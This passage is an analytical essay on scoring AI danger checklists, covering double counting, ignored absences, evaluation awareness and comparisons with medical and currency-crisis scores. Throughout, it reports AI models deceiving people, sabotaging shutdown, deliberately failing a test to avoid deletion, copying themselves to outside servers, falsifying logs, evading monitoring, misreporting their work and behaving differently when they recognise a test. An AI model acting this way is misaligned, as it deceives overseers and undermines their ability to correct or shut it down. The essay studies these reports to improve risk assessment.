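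So a list that mixes capabilities with behaviour should contain more independent evidence than a list of capability tests alone. But weak correlation doesn't make an indicator good, since a coin toss is independent of every test on the list and has a likelihood ratio of 1. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared the results of 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Some may measure something other than what their names suggest. The bias test BBQ, for example, includes a question that mentions Maria and John going to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results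 on other bias tests.

### One observation, several points

Correlated tests are still separate tests, whereas double counting gives several points to one observation, which is easy to do by filing it under several headings. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do this with the coding assistant that deleted a live database and then lied about it, which they label deception, self-preservation and scheming. They see a similar pattern in an earlier safety test of GPT-4, in which the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model hired a person online to solve it and, when the person asked whether it was a robot, claimed to have a vision impairment.

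These categories overlap by definition. In the Institute's framework, deception means creating false beliefs, self-preservation includes concealing errors, and scheming includes hiding or inventing reasons for an action. So an assistant that lies to cover up a mistake counts as both deceptive and self-preserving, and nearly counts as scheming. The GPT-4 test is much better evidence of deception than of self-preservation, because GPT-4 had made no mistake to hide and faced no threat of being shut down.

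If each label had a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the ten-indicator example, counting all three would multiply the odds of danger by 27 and raise its probability from 5% to 59%. Counting the cover-up once would raise the probability from 5% to 14%.

The labelling also affects the Institute's warning level. One criterion for Level 4 is three indicators in a single case, but the wording is unclear about whether the other criteria must also be met. If not, one lie about one mistake could justify a "severe" warning only because the definitions overlap.

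One incident can supply three pieces of evidence if each label is based on different behavior. Suppose the logs had recorded the assistant planning the deletion days earlier while reporting normal progress, and later blocking an operator who tried to switch it off. The planning would be evidence of scheming and the blocking would be evidence of self-preservation, even if the assistant had never lied about the database. In the actual incident, all three labels are based mainly on the cover-up.

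Splitting a category has a similar effect. The Institute's indicator for unauthorised resource acquisition covers access, permissions, data and human help. As written, a system that improperly obtained all four would score 1/7. If the list's makers gave each its own entry, the list would have ten items and the same system would score 4/10. The evidence would be the same, but the share of indicators triggered would rise from 14% to 40%. (People also tend to give higher estimates for a danger when someone splits it into parts, which is a separate problem.)

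Several reports of one study can inflate a score too. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that models behaved better when they realised they were being evaluated. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite both OpenAI's announcement and the research paper for this one finding, but someone tallying the footnotes would count two. They also list the finding under both deception and scheming, so a careless tally could give it four points. Repetition is harder to spot when later writers don't name their sources, and a reporting loop of this kind affected a Soviet warning programme in the 1980s.

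In the ten-indicator example, six hits and four absences gave a 71% probability of danger. Suppose the six hits turn out to be two findings entered three times each. There are then only two hits and four absences, and the calculation becomes:

1/19 × 3² × 0.5⁴ = 9/304, or about 3%

The checklist score is still 6/10, but the probability of danger is now below the 5% base rate, because the two findings multiply the odds by 9 and the four absences divide them by 16. Counting the same absence more than once causes the opposite error and understates the danger. If the four absences were also a single failed search entered four times, the probability would be 19%.

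### Telling confirmation from repetition

Agreement can still be informative. Scientists rightly trust a result more after other teams reach it by other methods, and a rule that allowed only one report per finding would discard that confirmation. A second result adds support when it could easily have come out differently if the first was wrong.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models really resist being shut down. A team's test catches 90% of them. It also flags 20% of the other 800, because the flagged models misread an ambiguous instruction.

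| Evidence | Models flagged that resist shutdown | Models flagged that don't | Chance that a flagged model resists shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One team's test | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| A second team repeats the same test | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| A second team also flags the model, using its own test with unrelated errors | 162 | 32 | 84% |

Repeating the same test can catch a fluke or a clerical error, but if the models misread an instruction the first time, they may misread it again. A better check removes the suspected cause of error. After OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in most of Palisade Research's original trials, Palisade tried clearer instructions stating that shutdown took priority. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that this reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in some models. Confusion over the instructions therefore probably explained some of the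 original result but not all of it, which more trials with the original wording could not have shown.

Results from different models can also come from the same test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that several leading models "independently exhibited similar survival strategies", such as copying themselves to another server. The models came from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the finding isn't a quirk of one company's training. But the evidence comes from one study by one team, and if its scenarios encouraged this behaviour, they did so for every model. A different team finding the behaviour in its own scenarios would add much more evidence than testing another model in the same scenarios.

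The grading method can also create agreement. Desai and colleagues examined whether pairs of benchmarks ranked models more similarly when they claimed to measure the same thing or when they used the same scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect. When they split the benchmarks only by whether another AI model graded them, sharing an AI grader strongly predicted agreement, and sharing a subject did not. Two deception tests graded by an AI model might therefore agree partly because of the grader. A human review of the same transcripts, or a test whose outcome a computer can check directly, would be a better check than a second AI-graded test.

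Measures of overall progress can also share an error. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and time horizons measure how long a task AI can complete. Both showed AI progress speeding up in 2024, but a forum post, *General capability*, argues that this agreement may come from a shared measurement flaw, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. Someone could test this by checking whether the speed-up also appears on tasks that nobody chose with AI in mind, such as a company's ordinary backlog of work.

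Wang and colleagues give a more convincing case of agreement. Models that avoided harmful tasks when working as agents also tended to refuse forbidden requests in a separate jailbreak test. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests concern willingness to help with harm, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of safety. The same study shows that correlations from small samples can mislead. Two of its benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18.

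Independent studies can make us surer that a behaviour occurs, but together they can't be stronger evidence of danger than knowing for certain that it occurs. Suppose that 60% of dangerous projects and 20% of safe ones have a model that resists shutdown, and that each study of a project has the error rates in the table above. One positive study raises the probability of danger from 5% to 9%, and a second, independent one raises it to 12%. A hundred would raise it to 14%, the same as if we knew for certain that the model resists shutdown, but a tally that gave each positive study a point would have added a hundred points.

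## Counter-evidence and missing signs

Most lists of warning signs include only signs of danger, so a study can add points to the total but never subtract them. A test that finds nothing adds zero points, and a threshold that one model has crossed still counts as crossed regardless of what later models do. The score therefore cannot fall, even when the danger is decreasing.

All seven indicators in the Institute for Security and Technology's framework describe bad behaviour, so a team that searched thoroughly for scheming and found none would have nowhere to record that result.

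### What an absence is worth

In the ten-indicator example, six hits and four absences give a 71% probability of danger. Leaving out the absences changes the calculation to:

1/19 × 3⁶ = 729/19, or about 97%

The error is larger for projects with few hits. A typical safe project shows two of the ten signs, and its true probability of danger is 0.2%. Ignoring the eight missing signs raises the estimate to 32%. Longer lists make the error worse, because a safe project will show about ten out of fifty such signs by chance, and counting only those ten hits gives a probability above 99.9%.

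Seeing a sign is often much more informative than not seeing it, so unequal weights for hits and absences are often correct. But both weights come from the same two probabilities: how often dangerous projects show the sign and how often safe ones do. The three signs below have the same likelihood ratio for a hit.

| Sign | Dangerous projects that show it | Safe projects that show it | Ratio for a hit | Ratio for an absence |
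| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 6% | 2% | 3 | 0.96 |
| As in the ten-indicator example | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Common | 96% | 32% | 3 | 0.06 |

When six of ten signs appear and four are absent, ignoring the absences does almost no harm if the signs are rare, because the probability is 97% either way. If the signs are common, ignoring the absences raises the probability from the correct 0.05% to 97%.

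If a sign is more likely when the danger is real, its absence is more likely when the danger is not real, so the likelihood ratio for an absence is always below 1. Setting that ratio to exactly 1 in effect assumes that the sign is very rare. This assumption may be reasonable for a model copying itself to an outside server, but it is a poor one for hacking skill, which nearly every system capable of escaping would have.

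### Tests that nobody ran

If nobody has looked for a sign, its likelihood ratio is 1 and nothing should be deducted for it. A score of 6/10 can therefore mean a probability of 97% if the other four signs were never tested, or 71% if they were tested and not found.

A tally can also rank projects in the wrong order when evaluators test some more than others. A project that shows all three of the signs it was tested for has a 59% chance of being dangerous. A project that shows four out of ten has a 6% chance but a higher score. The tally penalises developers for testing thoroughly, because each extra test can raise the score but never lower it.

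Many searches fall between these cases. If evaluators detect a sign only half the time it is there, they will see it in 30% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones. The ratio for finding the sign is still 3, but the ratio for not finding it rises from 0.5 to 0.78. If they detect it only one time in ten, the second ratio rises to 0.96, so finding nothing is very weak evidence of safety. A useful checklist would therefore include how hard evaluators looked for each sign, and when.

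A test can also fail to produce usable evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That result should be recorded as blank, even though the evaluator had run tests.

### When a model recognises the test

The best reason to discount clean results in general is that a model may be able to tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the absence of warning signs in its test results is weak evidence that they would be absent in real use.

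The 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behave better when they recognise a test, and models such as o3 often showed this awareness in their written reasoning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the evidence as causal and report that part of the measured fall in covert behaviour seemed to come from models noticing the tests.

In a follow-up in March 2026, OpenAI traced the habit to o3's training. During a period of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment training, o3 began to remark more often that it was in an alignment test, from 2% of such tests to 20.6%. In one test, by the time OpenAI released o3, the share of runs in which it falsified logs had fallen from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share in which it wrote about graders and monitors in its reasoning had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had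 come to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write such thoughts down.

Tests of ability have the same weakness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recounts another result from 2025, in which o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that developers would delete high-scoring models. It worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. This was not its usual behaviour, since OpenAI found that the released o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of runs in a similar test. But a checklist would record each run with such misbehaviour as the absence of a dangerous ability.

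Newer models are better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older models. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it has recognised a test. O'Brien reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

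However, a model can recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. The effect may also differ between models from the same company. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, whereas Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work on one unusual task. If they hold up, a clean result from Fable 5.2 should be discounted much more than one from Fable 5.1.

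Concealment has a second consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose dangerous projects hide half of their signs, so that each sign appears in 30% of them instead of 60%, while safe projects still show it 20% of the time. The ratio for an absence rises from 0.5 to 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, so absences lose nearly all their force. But the ratio for a hit falls from 3 to 1.5, because a larger share of the hits now comes from safe projects. With six hits and four absences, the calculation becomes:

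1/19 × 1.5⁶ × 0.875⁴ = 0.35, or about 26%

| Hits out of ten | Probability without concealment | Probability with concealment | Absences ignored, hits at full strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.005% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 32% |
| 4 | 6% | 11% | 81% |
| 6 | 71% | 26% | 97% |
| 8 | 99% | 51% | over 99% |

Concealment makes a clean record much less reassuring and a high count less alarming. After ten absences, the probability of danger is 1.4% with concealment, compared with 0.005% without it. Someone who ignores absences because models hide their behaviour, but still lets every hit triple the odds, gets the figures in the last column.

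This calculation assumes that only dangerous systems change their behaviour in tests. If safe systems also avoid half of the false signs, perhaps because they read instructions more carefully when a task looks like a test, the rates are 30% for dangerous systems and 10% for safe ones. These are the same rates as in a search that misses half the signs, and six hits out of ten give 93%.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose and telling it a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. This may be compatible with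 peralice's finding, since the line added to that task also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes how this happens with Gemini models. In one task, the model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and 30% of the hints are wrong. Gemini often looked up the answer or got around the rules in some other way, even when it was asked not to cheat and allowed to give up. Across three sets of tests, it behaved unethically less often when it identified a trap or a safety test in its reasoning, and more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or fiction. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the interpretation caused the behaviour. But the researchers conclude that such tests often can't set even an upper or a lower limit on how often a model will misbehave in real use.

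If puzzle-solving of this kind raised the rate of hits to 70% among dangerous projects and 50% among safe ones, six hits out of ten would leave the probability of danger unchanged at 5%. The same score can therefore correspond to a probability of 5%, 26%, 71% or 93%, depending on how models respond to tests.

Readers need to know how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior and in which direction, but developers don't always report this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

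Developers can measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that awareness. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card describing an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it mentioned tests less often. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately but stayed below the rate of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A clean test result from that model was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appeared, but it was still some evidence.

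Records of real use avoid staged tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote code. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions, and agents seriously misrepresented their success at about the same rate. Models also seem to think about graders much less in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled. When a sign is missing from records like these, that is better evidence than when it is missing from a test that the model recognised. But everyday coding rarely gives a model the chance to steal its own weights, so even a million clean sessions might include no real test for that danger.

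### Points that never expire

A score can rise without any new danger if signs still count after they disappear. Suppose evaluators check for ten signs every quarter, and each sign has a 5% chance of appearing in a safe project and a 15% chance of appearing in a dangerous one. A safe project will show an average of 0.5 signs per quarter. If every sign stays on the list once it appears, the project's average score will be 4.6 after three years and 6.4 after five. Each point also becomes weaker evidence of danger. The likelihood ratio is 3 for a sign that appeared this quarter, but only 1.5 for one that has appeared at least once in five years.

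It makes sense to count some signs permanently. If a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make a weapon, the model will still be available in five years. But resistance to shutdown is the behavior of a particular model under particular instructions, and the developer can retrain or withdraw that model.

The Institute's warning levels have no time limit and no rule for moving down. Levels 0 and 1 both require a record with no real incidents. Read literally, that requirement rules out both levels permanently, because a coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025.

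Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking, a newer OpenAI model than o3, was less deceptive and more likely to admit that it was uncertain or had failed at a task. Their framework gives no instruction for using this evidence of improvement. The finding might not justify a lower level, since people could still be using o3, and the newer model may have recognised some of its tests as tests. The answer depends on whether the level describes the worst system in use or the latest one, which the framework doesn't specify. A workable rule might lower the level from 2 to 1 after a year without a real incident, provided that the monitoring would probably have caught one.

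Anthropic's overall risk ratings are judgments rather than totals, so they can move in either direction. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. If later evidence resolved that uncertainty, the company could lower the rating again without ignoring the incidents.

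Follow-up experiments are another reason to revise a point. Palisade Research's original shutdown trials with o3 would earn one point on most checklists, and its later trials with clearer instructions should change how much that point counts. The size of the change can be worked out for the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 of which really resist shutdown. The original test flags 180 of those, along with 160 others that fail only because the instruction is ambiguous. Suppose a retest with clear instructions flags 90% of the 180 again, but only 10% of the 160.

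| Result | Models that really resist | Models that don't | Chance that the model resists | Combined likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original test only | 180 | 160 | 53% | 4.5 |
| Sabotages shutdown again under clear instructions | 162 | 16 | 91% | 40.5 |
| Stops under clear instructions | 18 | 144 | 11% | 0.5 |

A permanent point would be wrong whether or not the model keeps resisting. If it does, its score should rise by much more than the original point. If it stops, the two results together are mild evidence *against* resistance, and the probability drops below the 20% that applied before any testing.

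Palisade's results were mixed, so the point should become stronger for the models that continued and weaker or negative for those that stopped. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that some models claimed to have complied while describing actions meant to prevent the shutdown, which is a separate reason for concern about their honesty. However, Google DeepMind finds that most of the examples of misbehaviour it has seen or reproduced from real use have a plausible innocent explanation, such as ambiguous instructions or well-intentioned bad judgement. Follow-ups are therefore valuable before anyone treats a point as settled.

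### The case for leaning towards danger

Missing a catastrophe is far worse than raising a false alarm, which justifies acting when the probability is still low. How low depends on how bad each mistake would be. Defenders of one-way scores can argue that a score should therefore err towards danger, but the difference in harm doesn't justify telling people that the probability is 97% when the evidence supports 71%.

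Suppose inspectors examine every project with at least a 5% chance of being dangerous. In the ten-indicator example, 500 of 10,000 projects are dangerous. With correct probabilities, the inspectors will examine every project with four or more hits, which includes 473 dangerous projects and 1,148 safe ones. If they ignore absences, no project's estimated probability can fall below the 5% base rate, so they will have to examine all 10,000. They will find the remaining 27 dangerous projects, but they will also inspect another 8,352 safe ones. If they decide the extra inspections are worthwhile, they could make that choice openly by lowering the threshold.

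An inflated probability also can't guide several decisions that have different thresholds. A company might reasonably add logging when the probability of danger is 2%, and stop training only when it reaches 40%. A project with four hits has a 6% chance of being dangerous, so it needs the logging but shouldn't be stopped. If an analyst ignores the missing signs and reports 81%, the company will stop the training too.

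A better argument for a score that leans high is that it offsets institutions' tendency to discount warnings. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA, the American cyberdefence agency, writes that institutions repeatedly dismiss evidence because acting before danger is certain seems costly or alarmist. Examples include the intelligence reports before the attacks of September 11, engineers' concerns about cold weather before the Challenger explosion, and studies of tsunami risk before the Fukushima meltdown. The article argues that recent AI incidents are similarly easy to dismiss because they caused no serious harm.

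These examples show that institutions can ignore good warnings, but all of them ended in disaster. To estimate how much institutions discount warnings in general, we would also need the warnings that were not followed by disaster, including those that people were right to ignore. Leaving those out is the same mistake as leaving missing signs out of a score.

Even if the discount is real, inflating the score does not reliably correct for it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and readers habitually cut the odds they hear to a third. An analyst who reports 50%, or even odds, will bring those readers back to 25% but mislead anyone who takes the report at face value. Once readers learn that the analyst triples the odds, they will cut them to a ninth and arrive at 10%, the same figure they would have reached from an honest report of 25%.

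The article's remedy doesn't require inflated numbers. It proposes a weekly council of government officials and AI companies to write down the evidence for and against each plausible scenario, and a senior White House official responsible for deciding what to do. The council would also ask which plausible explanation of the signals is the most dangerous. That is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, and the probability of each explanation can still be estimated from the evidence.

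### When good results hide a serious danger

A score that subtracts points for favourable results can also understate risk, because many such results can cancel one serious finding. Suppose a test shows that a model has tried to copy its weights to an outside server, and this finding has a likelihood ratio of 8. Twenty clean results on tests of politeness and truthfulness, each with a ratio of 0.9, would multiply the odds by about 0.12 and cancel the finding. But those tests probably overlap, and a polite model might still copy itself. A clean result should lower the probability only of a danger that the test could have detected. To avoid giving supporting evidence too much weight, some intelligence analysts score only the evidence that conflicts with each hypothesis.

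A model that behaves better on average can also pose a greater risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company considered the model the best-aligned it had released by a significant margin, but also thought it likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often, but it was more capable and so could do more harm when it did. For example, if an older model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, and each mistake causes $10,000 of damage, the average damage is $10 per task. If a newer model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 5,000, but controls more important systems and causes $1 million of damage each time, the average is $200 per task. A score based on the rate of misbehaviour would fall even though the expected damage had risen twentyfold.

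A low rate of cheating can lead people to dismiss the exceptions. When peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark for cheating, the model cheated in close to 0% of attempts in almost every environment. Its answers looked so honest that peralice at first assumed the automatic grader was wrong about the attempts it marked as cheating. On closer inspection, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had made false claims about its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code.

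## How point scores have fared where outcomes are known

Psychologists, doctors and economists have used point scores for decades to predict outcomes they could later check. These simple sums have often ranked cases surprisingly well. They have been less accurate as probabilities, and in many studies nobody checked that accuracy.

### Equal weights against expert judgement

The best evidence for simple sums comes from psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a weighted sum of predictors "proper" if its weights are the ones that best fit known outcomes, and "improper" otherwise. The simplest improper model gives every predictor the same weight after putting them all on a common scale, since adding a test score of 680 to a grade average of 3.7 would be meaningless.

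Dawes compared predictions made with equal weights to those made by human judges and with fitted weights. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Outcome to predict | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
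| First-year grades of 90 Illinois graduate students (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses of different size, shape and shade | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison. Even random weights matched or beat the judges, as long as each predictor counted in the right direction. One comparison is weak because the 0.19 for Oregon's admissions committee is based on only 23 of the 111 students.

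Fitted weights did better than equal ones only for the psychiatric patients. That study had 11 predictors and 78 patients per predictor, while the study of grades had 10 predictors and only 9 students per predictor. Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal weights on new cases, because with fewer they reflect chance patterns in the sample. By that standard, fitting weights to ten AI warning signs would be worthwhile only with about 150 to 200 systems whose outcomes were known.

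Equal weights do well partly because a sum is not very sensitive to its weights. Suppose one score is X + 2Y and another is 2X + Y. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the two scores correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.93. But if X and Y correlate at −0.5, the scores correlate at only 0.50, and the choice of weights matters a great deal.

Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a fitted model could predict survival from the features the same doctors had recorded. This is a reason to let AI researchers choose the warning signs and to be suspicious of their overall impressions.

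His results depend on knowing whether a higher value of each predictor means a better or worse outcome. Higher test scores predict better grades for nearly everyone, regardless of the other predictors. The direction is less certain for some AI indicators, since a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse as a result.

The studies also measure how well scores rank cases, not how well they are calibrated. Doubling every prediction, or adding 30 to each, leaves a correlation unchanged. Dawes defends the use of correlation by pointing out that a graduate school with a fixed number of places only has to find the best applicants. An AI evaluator with time to study only 5 of 40 models closely has a similar problem, and an equal-weight score could be a good way to choose them. A published score of 6/10 for AI as a whole is different, because there are no other worlds to rank ours against.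 Readers want to know how large the danger is, and a high correlation doesn't show that the score measures this accurately.

### Medical scores and the missing table

Doctors often need a probability, since a treatment may be worth its side effects at a 20% risk but not at 5%. Researchers on the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, popularised a way to estimate one by adding up points. They fit a statistical model to the patients' outcomes, round its weights to whole points, and print a table that converts each total into a risk.

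Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team follows several thousand people for ten years and records who develops heart disease. It fits a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the log-odds of the disease. A 40-year-old who doesn't smoke or have diabetes starts with log-odds of −4 (in natural logarithms), a ten-year risk of 1.8%. Each further year of age adds 0.05, smoking adds 0.6 and diabetes adds 0.8.

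The team then makes one point equal to five years of age, or 0.25. Smoking is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4, which rounds to 2 points, and diabetes is worth 3.2, which rounds to 3. A 60-year-old smoker with diabetes gets 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 points.

| Total points | Ten-year risk where the team fitted the model | Ten-year risk where the disease is rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
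| 6 | 8% | 3% |
| 9 | 15% | 6% |
| 12 | 27% | 12% |

Rounding causes only a small error here, since the points give this patient a risk of 15% and the full model gives 17%. A doctor who used the first column for the second population would make a much larger error, overstating this patient's risk by a factor of two and a half, even though the points rank patients equally well in both populations. The Framingham score had this kind of problem when it overestimated heart disease among British patients. Researchers can correct it by keeping the points and replacing the table, but they need outcomes from the new population.

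Fitting all the weights together also reduces double counting. If smokers in the study are more likely to have diabetes, the regression weights for smoking and diabetes each reflect only what that factor adds to the prediction beyond the other. An expert who judges each sign separately and then adds up the points doesn't adjust for this overlap.

Many hospital scores have points but no table. Nurses measure vital signs such as breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure every few hours, give points for abnormal values, and call for help if the total is high. Hospitals use such scores hundreds of millions of times a year. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 articles about them, 84 of which tested a score on patients whose data had not been used to develop it.

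Of those 84 tests, 69 measured discrimination, the chance that a score ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who didn't. The results ranged from 55%, barely better than chance, to 96%. Only 13 or 15 tests measured calibration (the review gives both figures), and just four plotted predicted risks against observed ones, the method the reviewers recommend.

Calibration often couldn't be checked because, as Gerry and colleagues point out, a whole-number score has to be matched to probabilities first. Britain's National Early Warning Score, for example, runs from 0 to 20, but a total of 7 doesn't mean that 35% of such patients are expected to die. Ten of the research teams that fitted a statistical model then simplified it, usually into points, without giving a way to convert the points back into a risk.

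The British score also resembles an AI warning list in that experts chose its weights by consensus. It is now mandatory throughout the National Health Service, and 40 of the 84 studies tested it. But Gerry and colleagues think claims of ample validation may be misleading, since the methods were generally poor. They rated all 95 articles at high risk of bias. For example, many researchers discarded patients with incomplete records, who may have been healthier or sicker than the rest.

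Small samples were another common problem. The reviewers want at least 100 patients who had the outcome, and preferably more than 200, but a quarter of the tests had fewer than 35. Since only about 1% to 2% of patients have these outcomes, a test needs 5,000 to 10,000 patients to include 100 who had one.

About half of the tests also counted deaths or other events up to 30 days later, or at any time before the patient left hospital. A score can do well on such a test by picking out people who are generally very ill, without warning that any of them is about to get worse. Gerry and colleagues recommend a window of a few days at most. An AI list could likewise identify the most capable models without showing which is close to causing harm.

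A score that ranks patients well can still help a doctor decide whom to see first. But a hospital must also choose the total that triggers an urgent call, and the number of calls and missed emergencies depends on the risk at each total.

### Warning signals for currency crises

Economists have tried something even closer to an AI tripwire list to warn of currency crises, which are sharp falls in the value of a country's money or in the foreign reserves that its central bank uses to defend it. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998) proposed monitoring a set of economic indicators for unusual behaviour. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

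Each threshold is a percentile of the indicator's past values in the same country. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, a signal occurs whenever credit is growing faster than it did in 80% of that country's past months. The economists choose the percentile that gives the lowest *noise-to-signal ratio* in past data. This ratio is the share of calm months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. An indicator that signals in 10% of calm months and 40% of pre-crisis months has a ratio of 0.25. The inverse of this ratio is the likelihood ratio of a hit, which is 4 in this example.

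Choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio can mean choosing one that almost never triggers. A stricter threshold that signalled in 0.5% of calm months and 4% of pre-crisis months would have a ratio of 0.125, which looks twice as good, but it would miss 96% of the pre-crisis months.

Kaminsky then combined the signals into one score, weighting each by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. The table compares some of those weights with weights based on logarithms, which would be correct if the signals were conditionally independent. The ratios come from *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), in which Berg and Pattillo rebuilt the system with data from 23 countries. The last column is scaled to give the exchange rate the same weight under both rules.

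| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Kaminsky's weight | Weight based on logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation-adjusted exchange rate, compared with its trend | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Growth of the money supply relative to reserves | 0.39 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Growth of exports | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Growth of credit relative to the economy | 0.78 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Export prices relative to import prices | 0.93 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

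The two rules give strong indicators nearly the same weight, but Kaminsky's gives weak ones too much. Relative export prices, which are almost worthless as a warning, get five times the weight they should. Kaminsky's final step partly corrects for this by setting the probability of a crisis at each score to how often that score had preceded a crisis in past data. As in the Framingham method, the probability comes from recorded outcomes rather than from the points themselves.

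Berg and Pattillo tested how well the system would have warned of the Asian financial crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, then calculated a probability of crisis for each country in each month from May 1995 to December 1996. They counted any probability above 25% as an alarm.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Share followed by a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
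| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 37% |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 24% |
| All country-months | 122 | 338 | 27% |

The system raised an alarm in only 25% of the pre-crisis months, and 63% of its alarms were false. An alarm was still some evidence of a coming crisis, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Raising the cut-off to 50% left only six alarms, five of them correct, but the system missed 96% of the pre-crisis months. The 460 country-months are also weaker evidence than 460 independent observations would be, because a single crisis could account for all 20 of a country's months.

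The system was better at ranking countries. Its average probabilities for 1996 had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how severely the 23 countries suffered in 1997. But it ranked Thailand, which suffered most, 16th, and it ranked the Philippines first, though seven countries suffered more.

The system's low probabilities were probably too low. Crises followed 24% of the months without an alarm, which would be about right if the system had given nearly all of those months a probability just under 25%, but many of its estimates were much lower. It gave Thailand and Indonesia probabilities below 17% throughout 1996, and both had severe crises the next year.

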